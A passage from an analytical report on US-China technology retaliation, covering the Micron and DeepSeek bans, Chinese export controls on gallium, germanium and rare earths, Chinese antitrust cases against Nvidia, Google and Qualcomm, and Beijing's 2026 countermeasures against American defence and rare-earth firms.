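| Supplier's right of reply | Supplies material on request; can complain about reviewers | 30 days to object; appeal to a federal court |
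| Money at stake | About one-eighth of Micron's revenue, by its own estimate | Probably little direct revenue |

The American procedure is fairer to the supplier. Homeland Security gave reasons that outsiders can examine and criticise, and DeepSeek could go to court. Micron had no right of appeal under the review rules and, as far as the public knows, was not told in detail what was wrong with its products. This difference undermines the Commerce Ministry's complaint that Washington is overstretching national security, although unfair treatment of Micron would not justify treating DeepSeek unfairly.

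The DeepSeek order is stricter in that American agencies have to remove DeepSeek from their systems, whereas a Chinese bank could keep using its Micron chips until they wore out. But the Micron ban applies to a much larger part of the economy, because it also covers companies in sectors such as finance and telecoms.

Micron also had far more to lose, because it was selling billions of dollars' worth of chips a year in China, while DeepSeek probably earned little from the US federal government. If Beijing measured "substantive harm" by lost sales, the order against DeepSeek would look minor compared with what China's own regulator did to Micron.

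## Gallium, germanium and rare earths, 2023 to 2026: withholding materials

Withholding minerals that American factories could not easily buy elsewhere gave Beijing more influence over Washington than the Micron ban had. From July 2023 the Commerce Ministry restricted exports of gallium and germanium, then graphite, antimony and rare earths. By the summer of 2025 American officials were lifting export restrictions of their own so that the shipments would resume.

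### Why these materials give leverage

Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and the world needs very little of it. American companies used about 19 tonnes in 2025, and US imports of the metal cost roughly $15 million, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), a summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS). China produced 99 percent of the world's newly extracted gallium that year. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany had stopped producing it by 2016, and the United States has extracted none since 1987.

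Chipmakers turn gallium into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, compounds that handle radio signals, light and high power better than silicon. Radar, satellite links, lasers and LEDs use these compounds. Phone makers can sometimes use silicon instead, but Schnebele reports that many defence applications have no effective substitute.

Germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and coal. Manufacturers use it in fibre-optic cable, infrared camera lenses and satellite solar cells. China is the leading producer, but Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026), also from the USGS, does not give its share because most producers keep their output private. Buyers have more alternatives than they do for gallium. A special glass can replace germanium in some infrared lenses, and refiners in Belgium, Canada and Germany also sell germanium. China is also a leading source of antimony, which is used in flame retardants,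 batteries and ammunition.

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mined an estimated 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69 percent, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). It refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining is harder to replace than mining, because the metals are so alike chemically that a plant has to repeat the separation hundreds of times. A country can therefore open a mine and still depend on China. Two of the scarcer metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures, which matters in car motors and missiles. Engine makers coat turbine parts with a third, yttrium, to stop them melting.

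Beijing gives up little income when it withholds these materials. In October 2026 China's rare earth exports, not counting finished magnets, were worth $82 million. Its computer chip exports that month were worth $39.6 billion, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026).

The damage to the United States also looks small relative to its whole economy. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* uses a USGS model to estimate that a complete halt to China's net exports of both metals would cut American output by $3.1 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. But American officials were worried about individual factories, such as those making radar, running out of gallium, and a national total is a poor measure of that harm.

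### Gallium and germanium: licences in 2023, a ban in 2024

On 3 July 2023 the Commerce Ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. The United States had imposed its chip controls nine months earlier. A more recent provocation came on 30 June, when the Netherlands, after long American pressure, published limits on exports of chipmaking machines. China recorded no exports of either metal in August, while companies waited for their licences. In October the United States tightened its chip controls anyway, and three days later the ministry announced a licence requirement for graphite used in batteries. In the summer of 2024 it extended the controls to antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond for cutting tools.

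These licences applied to buyers everywhere, but the next restrictions targeted only the United States. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration added 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted sales to China of the fast memory used with AI chips. The next day the ministry banned all dual-use exports to US military users and said it would "in principle" approve no exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to any American buyer. The speed of the response suggests that officials had a draft ready.

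The table uses figures from Schnebele, Tolcin and, for the gallium price, USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium price in China, per kg | $240 (June 2023) | $420 (October 2024) |
| Germanium metal price in Europe, per kg | $1,392 (2023 average) | $5,380 (October 2025) |
| China's exports of germanium metal, January to September | 36,656 kg (2023) | 7,520 kg (2025) |
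| US imports of germanium metal | 21,000 kg (2024) | 7,000 kg (2025) |
| US imports of gallium metal | 11,000 kg (2024) | 25,000 kg (2025) |

Surprisingly, American imports of gallium metal (last row) more than doubled in the year of the ban, although buyers paid about 30 percent more per kilogram. Schnebele does not explain the increase. Nearly all new gallium comes from China, so much of the imported metal was probably either Chinese gallium shipped through other countries or stock that traders already held abroad.

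The evidence of rerouting is stronger for antimony. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in nearly the whole of the previous three years. Thailand and Mexico each had only one antimony smelter, but both had suddenly become leading customers for Chinese antimony. The ministry had threatened to punish anyone who passed the materials on to Americans, and in May 2025 Chinese authorities began a campaign against mineral smuggling. But Chinese officials have limited means of finding out what traders abroad do with a shipment.

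The ban affected germanium more. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, but imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55 percent, which Tolcin attributes to buyers stocking up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods. Counting both, the United States imported about a quarter less germanium than in 2024. The ban made these metals scarcer and more expensive, but the United States could still import them.

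The ban also won China no concessions from Washington for 11 months. In January 2025, six weeks after the ban, the Biden administration published even broader controls on AI chips.

### The rare earth licences of April 2025

President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025, including an extra 34 percent on Chinese goods. Two days later, China's Commerce Ministry and customs agency began requiring export licences for seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and for magnets that contain them.

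The licence requirement covered exports to every country, so an American company could not get around it as easily by ordering through Japan or Thailand. The Japanese or Thai buyer also needed a licence and had to tell Chinese officials who would use the goods. The requirement therefore also hurt countries that had done nothing to provoke it.

Factories began to run short of magnets within weeks. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year before. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and European parts makers shut several production lines. Carmakers had little stock, and a missing magnet worth a few dollars can keep a car from being completed.

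Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* explains that, under a later clarification, exporters needed no licence for electronic components with the magnets already built in. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that several carmakers were considering having parts assembled in China for this reason. Beijing had not announced that as an aim, but it would have benefited Chinese industry.

The shortage soon changed the trade negotiations. In Geneva on 12 May, both governments cut their tariffs and China agreed to suspend the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. Washington expected rare earth exports to resume and accused Beijing of breaking the agreement when licences remained slow. In late May it put pressure on Beijing by restricting exports to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane, which Chinese plastics makers buy from the United States. The two sides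 settled in London in June. China promised to speed up licences, and by early July Washington had lifted the three restrictions.

Washington had imposed the three restrictions only weeks earlier in order to trade them away, so not all of this counts as an American retreat. Its decision in July to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again was a bigger concession, because it had blocked them for security reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly connected the reversal to the magnet deal. Officials also justified it as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

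Supplies to American buyers did not fully recover. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium in the eight months before it required export licences and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Aerospace companies warned that they were rationing yttrium. In November 2025, as the truce began, China's magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while American imports were down 11 percent.

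China restricted the expensive rare earths that companies need in small amounts, so total import tonnage does not show the shortage. Johnston reports that the tonnage of American imports of rare earth compounds and metals rose by 169 percent in 2025, while their total value fell slightly because buyers were importing much more of the cheap, plentiful rare earths.

### The October 2025 rules and a motor sold from Japan to the Netherlands

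On 9 October 2025, ten days after the American affiliates rule took effect, Chinese officials issued six notices. These added five rare earths to the list, along with refining equipment, battery materials and superhard materials, and restricted the export of rare earth technology. The Chinese law firm Han Kun saw them as both a targeted reply to recent American restrictions and a further step in building China's own control system. They were probably both, since officials could hardly have drafted such detailed technical lists in ten days but could choose when to publish them.

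The most far-reaching notice was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which claimed authority over goods made outside China. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) calls this a first for China and compares it to two ways the US applies its export rules abroad, one covering foreign goods that contain enough US material and the other covering foreign goods made with US technology. The December 2024 ban applied to foreigners only if they passed on Chinese materials, but the new notice also covered products they made themselves.

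A foreign company would need the ministry's permission to export a listed product if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. The list covered magnets containing dysprosium, terbium or samarium, and the "parts, components, and modules" that contained those magnets. It also covered sputtering targets, the metal blocks that chipmakers use to deposit very thin layers.

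Suppose a Japanese company makes a precision motor and sells it for $20,000 to a Dutch company that builds machines for inspecting chips. The motor's magnets contain 80 grams of Chinese dysprosium. If dysprosium costs $300 a kilogram, the Chinese content is worth $24:

$24 ÷ $20,000 = 0.12 percent

The limit for this motor is $20, so the Japanese company needs a permit from Beijing to ship it to the Netherlands, even though no Chinese company is a party to the sale and Chinese rare earths account for only 0.12 percent of the motor's value. American rules on foreign products usually start at 25 percent American content, though some sensitive goods have no minimum.

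If the company cut the dysprosium to 60 grams, worth $18, the share would fall to 0.09 percent and the value test would no longer apply. The company could still need a permit if the magnets were made from Chinese rare earths with Chinese magnet technology, because that test has no minimum share.

Officials would in principle refuse its application if the sale was for military use, or if the customer was on China's export control list or at least half owned by a company on it. The ownership provision closely resembles the American affiliates rule. Officials would decide case by case if the Dutch machines were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include all the most advanced ones, and would do the same for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing would thus have had a say over the supply chain for the chips that Washington was trying to keep from China.

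The Japanese company would also have to give its customer a declaration of the Chinese content. If the Dutch company put the motor in a $5 million machine, the dysprosium would be worth far less than the new limit of $5,000. If it sold the motor to a factory in South Korea as a spare part, it would need its own permit. To comply, each company would have to know how many grams of dysprosium its magnets contained and where the metal came from, and many did not know this.

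SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025) reprints official questions and answers in which the ministry described controls on such items as "an internationally common practice". That is a fair point about the method, since Washington had applied its own rules to foreign-made chips for years. But the 0.1 percent limit was much stricter than the usual American one, and it would have affected ordinary manufacturers in countries outside the dispute.

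Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November and controls on "critical software", but neither took effect. Under the trade truce, China paused the October rules and Washington paused the affiliates rule, which could have cut off thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China's pause came before its permit requirement for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, so no Japanese company ever had to apply for a permit.

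Beijing therefore got rid of a damaging American rule by suspending month-old controls that had barely begun to work. The older American limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment stayed in place, and China had to promise easier access to rare earths.

### What China paused, and what happened when the pause ran out

China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and the stricter graphite checks that came with it. The suspension runs through 27 November 2026, according to MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025).

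On 24 November, three days before the ban was due to resume, the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed that the extension was not "an elimination of China's export-control regime" and lasted only two months, according to a Voice of America story in Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Zhou Mi, of the ministry's think tank, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

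The timing partly supports Zhou. A week earlier, the ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on remote access to advanced chips. It could have carried out that threat by doing nothing and letting the ban return, but it extended the pause shortly after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The day after the announcement, Washington published plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, so Beijing may have to make the same choice in January with relations in a worse state.

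Unless Beijing also extends the pause on the October rules again, the notice on foreign-made goods will take effect on 11 January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*. Several controls were never part of the pause:

| Control still in force | Who needs permission or is shut out |
| --- | --- |
| Licences for gallium, germanium and graphite (2023) and for antimony and superhard materials (2024) | Buyers in all countries |
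| Ban on exporting rare earth processing technology (2023) | Buyers in all countries |
| Ban on dual-use exports for military use (December 2024) | US military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Buyers in all countries |

The April licensing controls matter most. They were still in force in December 2025, and only selected exporters had general licences, according to USGS's *Yttrium* (2026). Washington had claimed that general licences would in effect remove the controls.

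A licensing system lets officials slow exports to one country without announcing it. Chinese customs data show that magnet shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August 2026, 20 percent less than in July and 13 percent less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). One month's drop may only reflect ordinary changes in orders. But *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) found that over the first half of the year China exported more magnets than ever and supplied most of the world freely, while holding back shipments to the United States and, since January, to Japan.

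### Does each use weaken the next?

CSIS says that China's export controls have "backfired" by pushing other countries to build supply chains without China, yet it also says that the controls have repeatedly restrained Washington from using its own tariffs, sanctions and blacklists. Washington's decision in June 2026 to put off blacklisting DeepSeek fits the second claim, though the reports about it did not mention rare earths.

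The US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to replacing Chinese supplies, according to CSIS. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main US rare earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of strong magnets. The oxide sold for an average of $69 a kilogram that year. The guarantee protects MP Materials from the cheap Chinese supply that had driven earlier Western producers out of business. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium oxide in Malaysia, the first commercial production outside China.

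Output has been slower to change. S&P Global (2026) collected production figures and analysts' forecasts for three of the largest companies:

| Company | 2025 output, tonnes | 2026 forecast, tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MP Materials (US) | 51,000 | 48,000 |
| Lynas (Australia) | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| China Northern Rare Earth | 95,000 | 103,000 |

MP's figure is for concentrate, a half-processed ore, so the companies' figures are not strictly comparable. But analysts expected the Chinese company to add more in a year than the other two combined. Beijing is also trying to slow its competitors. It banned exports of its refining technology in 2023, and the suspended October rules would have required Chinese specialists to get permission before helping foreign projects.

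Japan has been trying for longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. In 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, China restricted rare earth exports to Japan. The Japanese government then invested in mines abroad, including $250 million in Lynas, and in recycling and magnets that need less of the scarce metals. By common estimates, Japan reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Yet Japan was still exposed when Beijing imposed new restrictions in January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. China's magnet exports to Japan were 52 percent lower in July than a year earlier and 17 percent lower in August, and its exports of unwrought tungsten fell by 95 percent in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline* (2026).

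The United States is spending more than Japan did, but faces the same delays. From 1 January 2027, Pentagon rules bar weapons makers from using Chinese rare earth magnets. CSIS doubts they can comply on time. It expects American and Australian suppliers to meet a considerable part of defence needs by the end of the decade. It is less sure those suppliers can meet the needs of carmakers and other civilian buyers, especially for heavier metals such as dysprosium.

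China could lose its hold over gallium sooner, because the world uses so little of it. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* reports that Alcoa, an American aluminium company, plans to extract about 100 tonnes a year at its Wagerup refinery in Western Australia, with support from the American, Australian and Japanese governments. That is around a tenth of world demand but five times what American companies used in 2025. If the plant works, a future Chinese ban on gallium would mostly just raise its price.

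The two claims are compatible because they apply to different periods. Withholding rare earths has influenced Washington more than any other Chinese measure since 2019, and it could do so again for several years. But each use gives foreign governments another reason to pay for expensive mines and refineries, so Beijing has reason to save it for high-stakes disputes.

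## Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm, 2024 to 2025: investigations of single companies

An antitrust case against one American company harms far fewer bystanders than withholding rare earths does. Between December 2024 and October 2025, China's antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), opened cases against Google and the chip designers Nvidia and Qualcomm. In the same period, the Commerce Ministry put Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, and TechInsights, a chip research firm, on its unreliable entity list.

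### Why an antitrust case suits retaliation

SAMR can open a case in a day, with a short notice and no published evidence. It released "scant details" about the Google investigation, according to Trivium China's *China reportedly drops antitrust probe into Google* (2025). Chan's *China says Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, according to a preliminary investigation* (2025) reports that even SAMR's preliminary finding against Nvidia was one sentence long.

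Once a case is open, officials can publish a finding, impose a fine, leave the company waiting or drop the matter. The company can't easily predict what it stands to lose. The maximum fine for an unlawful merger depends on how SAMR judges the effect on competition. Under the 2022 amendments to the Anti-Monopoly Law, it is 10 percent of the previous year's sales if the merger harms competition or might do so, and 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if not. Caixin Global (2025) put Qualcomm's possible penalty at up to $1.8 billion, a tenth of the $17.8 billion the company made in China in 2024. SAMR can also order a company to undo a merger.

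Investors reacted mildly to the investigations. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5 percent on the day SAMR opened its case. After the preliminary finding, they dropped more than 2 percent in premarket trading, according to Caixin Global (2025), but ended the day almost unchanged. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose on the day of the Google announcement.

Qualcomm's shares fell 7.3 percent on 10 October 2025, the day its case became public, but a US tariff threat probably caused most of the drop. Bloomberg's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm's Autotalks Deal* (2025) reported that the shares were little changed shortly after trading began, when investors already knew about the investigation. Later that morning President Trump threatened new tariffs over China's rare earth rules, and American chip shares in general fell by more than 6 percent.

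Beijing has more power before a merger closes, because SAMR can withhold approval. In 2018, during the first round of Trump's tariffs, Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP after waiting almost two years for China's consent. Nvidia got approval, but with conditions that SAMR could later accuse it of breaking.

### Nvidia and the promise to keep supplying China

In 2019, Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. SAMR was concerned that the combined company could refuse to supply customers, force them to buy its products in bundles or make its equipment work badly with competitors' products. In April 2020, SAMR approved the purchase with seven conditions, two of which it kept secret.

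EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026) describes the five public conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and it could not force customers to buy its processors and Mellanox's equipment together. It also had to keep both compatible with other companies' products, protect those companies' confidential information and honour Mellanox's open-source commitments.

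Another of Nvidia's promises became public only in December 2026. Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, told two US House committees that Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel. Teter believed Chinese regulators feared that a move to the United States could cut off Chinese customers, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). He said Nvidia had already planned to keep the operations in Israel.

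The House Select Committee on the CCP called Nvidia's promise a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" in *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). That is a loaded description of a promise to a merger regulator, especially one that Nvidia says required no change of plan. Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of SAMR's two secret conditions, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). The Associated Press says the concession was redacted in documents, which suggests it was one of them.

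If Teter is right about the motive, Chinese officials were already using merger conditions in 2020 to guard against American export controls. From October 2022, Washington's chip controls meant Nvidia could sell only weaker versions of its AI chips in China. SAMR opened its investigation of Nvidia on 9 December 2024, a week after another round of American chip controls.

On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). SAMR did not say publicly what the company had done wrong. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, the regulator objected that Nvidia had complied with US export controls by selling degraded products in China.

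This complaint has some legal basis, since Nvidia had promised to keep supplying Chinese customers and then stopped selling them its best chips. But Nvidia was obeying American law, as Huawei's suppliers were in 2019. The restriction also reduced Nvidia's sales and helped its Chinese competitors, so it is hard to see an abuse of market power. The alleged breach had been common knowledge for about two years when SAMR opened the case.

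No fine or final decision had become public by early December 2026. The 2020 decision allowed Nvidia to ask SAMR to remove the conditions after six years, a period that ended in April 2026. SAMR would decide based on competition in the market, which gives it another opportunity to help or hinder the company. So far, the unpublished instructions to Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips have probably cost Nvidia far more than the antitrust case.

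### Google and the phone makers

SAMR announced its Google investigation on 4 February 2025, just as an extra 10 percent American tariff on Chinese goods took effect. Google had closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010, and the authorities block most of its services, so it had little business there to lose.

Chinese phone makers depend on Google's Android operating system, and their phones are hard to sell outside China without Google's app store and maps. China's antitrust probe of Google centred on Android's dominance and its effect on companies such as Oppo and Xiaomi, according to the Financial Times report in OODA Loop's *China drops Google antitrust probe during US trade talks*.

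The investigation of Google had a serious complaint behind it. In 2018 the European Commission had fined Google €4.3 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search engine and browser if they wanted its app store. Reuters reported in September 2020 that Chinese officials were preparing a similar case, which Huawei had proposed the year before. If that report was right, Beijing had kept the complaint in reserve for more than four years. The merits of the case can explain why officials chose Android, but the tariff explains much better why they acted on that day.

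The investigation lasted about seven months. On 18 September 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing two people briefed on the decision, that SAMR was ending it. The regulator had not publicly announced the decision, and Google had not received formal notice, according to The Sun Daily's *China ends Google antitrust probe amid US trade talks, FT reports* (2025).

The newspaper interpreted the decision as a way to show flexibility while concentrating pressure on Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Beijing drops Google probe shifting focus to Nvidia in US trade talks*. Bloomberg's *China Drops Google Probe During US Trade Talks, FT Says* (2025) suggested it could be a peace offering before a phone call between Trump and Xi the next day. None of these reports mentions any change to Android's terms, which a regulator mainly concerned with helping Oppo and Xiaomi would normally have asked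 for before closing the case.

### Qualcomm and a purchase it had promised to abandon

Qualcomm's case is the best test of whether China's complaints were only pretexts, because SAMR made a specific accusation and says the company has admitted the facts.

In May 2023 Qualcomm announced that it would buy Autotalks, an Israeli company that makes chips that transmit a car's speed, location and braking to nearby vehicles to help prevent collisions. Autotalks was too small for the purchase to need Chinese approval automatically, but the Anti-Monopoly Law lets SAMR demand a filing for a smaller merger that might harm competition.

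On 12 March 2024, SAMR told Qualcomm to file for a review of its Autotalks purchase and not to complete it without approval. Two days later Qualcomm replied in writing that it was abandoning the deal, according to the timeline in Caixin Global (2025). In June 2025 it completed the purchase without notifying SAMR. SAMR published this history two days after opening its investigation and said Qualcomm had acknowledged the relevant facts, according to MLex's *China says Qualcomm admits to facts in unreported Autotalks deal* (2025).

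If that account is accurate, Qualcomm's breach is fairly clear. Regulators elsewhere shared SAMR's original concern about competition. The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission were both examining the deal when Qualcomm withdrew in March 2024, because Qualcomm and Autotalks were among the few important suppliers of these chips.

It is less clear how much harm the purchase did. By 2025 Autotalks was struggling to find customers. The Israeli business publication CTech calls Qualcomm's eventual offer a "low-value rescue" and reports that about 100 employees moved to Qualcomm. A failing company might have been a weak competitor even without the takeover. SAMR would have to consider this when choosing between a fine of at most 5 million yuan and one that could exceed a billion dollars.

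The timing still looks political. Qualcomm had announced the completed purchase in June, but SAMR did not act until 10 October, the day after Beijing announced its broad rare earth controls. The regulator said it had acted on a tip-off, but it could have learned of the deal from Qualcomm's announcement. Chinese officials most likely had a sound complaint and raised it when they wanted to put pressure on Washington. No fine or order to sell Autotalks had become public by early December 2026.

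### Illumina and TechInsights

The Commerce Ministry acted more openly against Illumina. On 4 February 2025, the same day as the Google case, it announced that it was adding the company to its unreliable entity list. It accused Illumina of breaking off normal dealings with Chinese companies and discriminating against them. On 4 March, when Washington raised its tariffs again, the ministry banned Illumina from exporting its DNA-sequencing machines to China.

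China accounted for about 7 percent of Illumina's revenue in 2024, or roughly $300 million. The ban put only part of this revenue at risk, because it covered the machines but not the chemicals needed for each use. Illumina still lowered its profit forecast and announced $100 million in cost cuts within a week. The ban also helped MGI Tech, a Chinese competitor that American lawmakers had been trying to shut out of federally funded research.

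The ministry lifted the export ban in November 2025 under the trade truce but left Illumina on the list because the listing came before the truce's cut-off date of 4 March.

TechInsights is a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. In 2023 it showed that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had produced an advanced processor for a Huawei phone despite American export controls. In early October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had also found parts from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's AI chips. Such findings help American officials see where their controls are failing.

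The ministry listed TechInsights on 9 October 2025 along with several arms and drone companies. It barred people and organisations in China from doing business with the firm and specifically from sending it data or sensitive information. TechInsights lost Chinese customers and sources but can still buy Huawei products abroad and examine them. The firm is privately owned and has not published a figure for its losses. The ministry's suspension of listings, renewed in November 2026, did not cover TechInsights.

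### How closely the cases followed the trade dispute

The table adds a case against DuPont, an American chemicals company, because SAMR publicly announced both its opening and its suspension.

| Date | Chinese decision | What was happening at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 December 2024 | Nvidia case opened | A week after new US chip controls |
| 4 February 2025 | Google case opened; Illumina listed | US tariff took effect that day |
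| 4 April 2025 | DuPont case opened | Two days after Trump announced tariffs on most countries |
| 22 July 2025 | DuPont case suspended | Six days before trade talks in Stockholm |
| 15 September 2025 | Preliminary finding against Nvidia | Second day of trade talks in Madrid |
| 18 September 2025 | Google case reportedly dropped | A day before Trump and Xi spoke by telephone |
| 9 and 10 October 2025 | TechInsights listed; Qualcomm case opened | Less than two weeks after the US affiliates rule took effect |

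Some of these matches could be coincidence, because the two governments argued or negotiated so often in this period that almost any date would fall near some event. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, in which SAMR opened cases after new American restrictions and eased them shortly before talks.

There is also some direct evidence that officials chose the date of the Nvidia finding. The regulator published it during the Madrid talks, but had reached its conclusion several weeks earlier and held back the announcement, according to sources cited in Engadget's *China says NVIDIA's Mellanox acquisition violated antitrust law*. Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) notes that China had also opened an anti-dumping investigation over the preceding weekend into American analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature.

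### What the truce did to the cases

In the truce, China promised to end its investigations of American chip companies, which applied to Nvidia and Qualcomm. It had reportedly ended its investigation of Google six weeks earlier.

But Nvidia's annual report shows that the company still thought fines and business restrictions were possible more than three months after the truce began. Either China had not yet kept this promise or the two governments understood it differently. According to the White House, China had promised only to "take steps" towards ending the investigations, with no deadline. Beijing also had a reason to keep the cases open, because closing them would leave it with less to offer in later talks.

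None of the three cases is known to have ended in a fine or a change in how the company does business. An earlier Chinese case against Qualcomm ended in both. In November 2013 the National Development and Reform Commission, which then shared responsibility for antitrust enforcement, began investigating the fees Qualcomm charged phone makers for its patents. Fifteen months later it fined the company about $975 million. Qualcomm also agreed to base its fees for phones sold in China on 65 percent of the phone's price instead of the full price, which saved Chinese manufacturers money.

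It is hard to tell what Beijing gained from the newer antitrust cases, because it also offered to suspend its rare earth controls in the same truce. The cases were probably a minor part of the bargain, since the magnet shortage had already stopped car production while Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm were still operating much as before.

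## The retaliation of June and August 2026

The trade truce left both governments free to add restrictions it did not cover. In June 2026 Beijing retaliated over a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". In August it retaliated over a series of bans by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms and radio equipment, and over a forced-labour blacklist that Homeland Security manages. China's Commerce Ministry led both rounds only months before it threatened measures over DeepSeek, so these rounds are the best guide to how the ministry now acts on its warnings.

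### The Pentagon's list

Congress ordered the Pentagon's list in Section 1260H of the annual defence act for 2021. The Pentagon can add a company that operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, if it has ties to China's armed forces, its security services or certain other state bodies. On 8 June 2026 it added 65 names, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Of these, 48 were subsidiaries of companies already listed. The other 17 included Alibaba, the search company Baidu, the carmakers BYD and NIO, the robot maker Unitree and WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies.

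The Pentagon's published reasons are short. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Alibaba as "indirectly affiliated" with the agency that oversees China's state-owned companies and affiliated with the industry ministry, but explains neither link. For several other companies, the Pentagon cites "Little Giant" status, which the Chinese government gives to promising specialist manufacturers. Beijing could reasonably object that many civilian companies have such ties.

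The list originally did little except damage the reputations of the companies on it. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with them. From 30 June 2027, it also won't be able to buy goods or services that include their products, though WilmerHale notes an exception for components.

Alibaba and BYD probably had few Pentagon orders to lose. The bigger danger was that private customers would avoid them. WuXi AppTec told an American court that some customers and suppliers had paused projects or begun to reconsider their dealings with it, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre.

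Chinese officials had time to prepare a response, because the Pentagon had announced an almost identical list on 13 February and then withdrawn it (DLA Piper, 2026). The Pentagon published the new version a few weeks after Trump visited Xi in Beijing.

### The warning of 13 June and the bans of 22 June

The Foreign Ministry quickly promised "necessary measures". The Commerce Ministry was more definite in a statement on 13 June, telling Washington to revoke the listings without delay and treat Chinese companies fairly. Otherwise, it said, China would take "resolute and effective countermeasures" and the United States would bear the consequences.

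Even then, retaliation was uncertain. Geopolitechs had put the chance at only about 30 percent, according to its *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026). When the Pentagon added Tencent and the battery maker CATL to the list in 2025, Beijing had protested strongly but taken no visible action.

This time the ministry acted nine days after its warning. On 22 June it barred dual-use exports to ten American companies by adding them to its export control list. Eight of the ten work mainly in defence. Red Cat and its subsidiary Teal Drones make military drones, Aveox makes electric motors, IMSAR makes small radars and Jaia Robotics makes robots that work in water. The other three are Oshkosh Defense, which builds army vehicles; L3Harris Maritime Services; and Ball Aerospace, a spacecraft maker now owned by the British arms company BAE Systems.

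The remaining two were MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which Washington is relying on to reduce US dependence on Chinese minerals. The US government owns part of both. It took 10 percent of USA Rare Earth in January 2026 as part of a $1.6 billion investment, according to *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026).

The ban also prohibits people and companies outside China from passing Chinese dual-use items on to the ten companies. For example, a distributor in South Korea that buys controlled magnets from a Chinese factory can no longer resell them to Teal Drones.

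The ministry allows exporters to apply for permission if an export is "genuinely necessary" in special circumstances. The notice does not define "necessary", so officials can decide how strictly to enforce the ban and can relax it for one customer without removing any company from the list.

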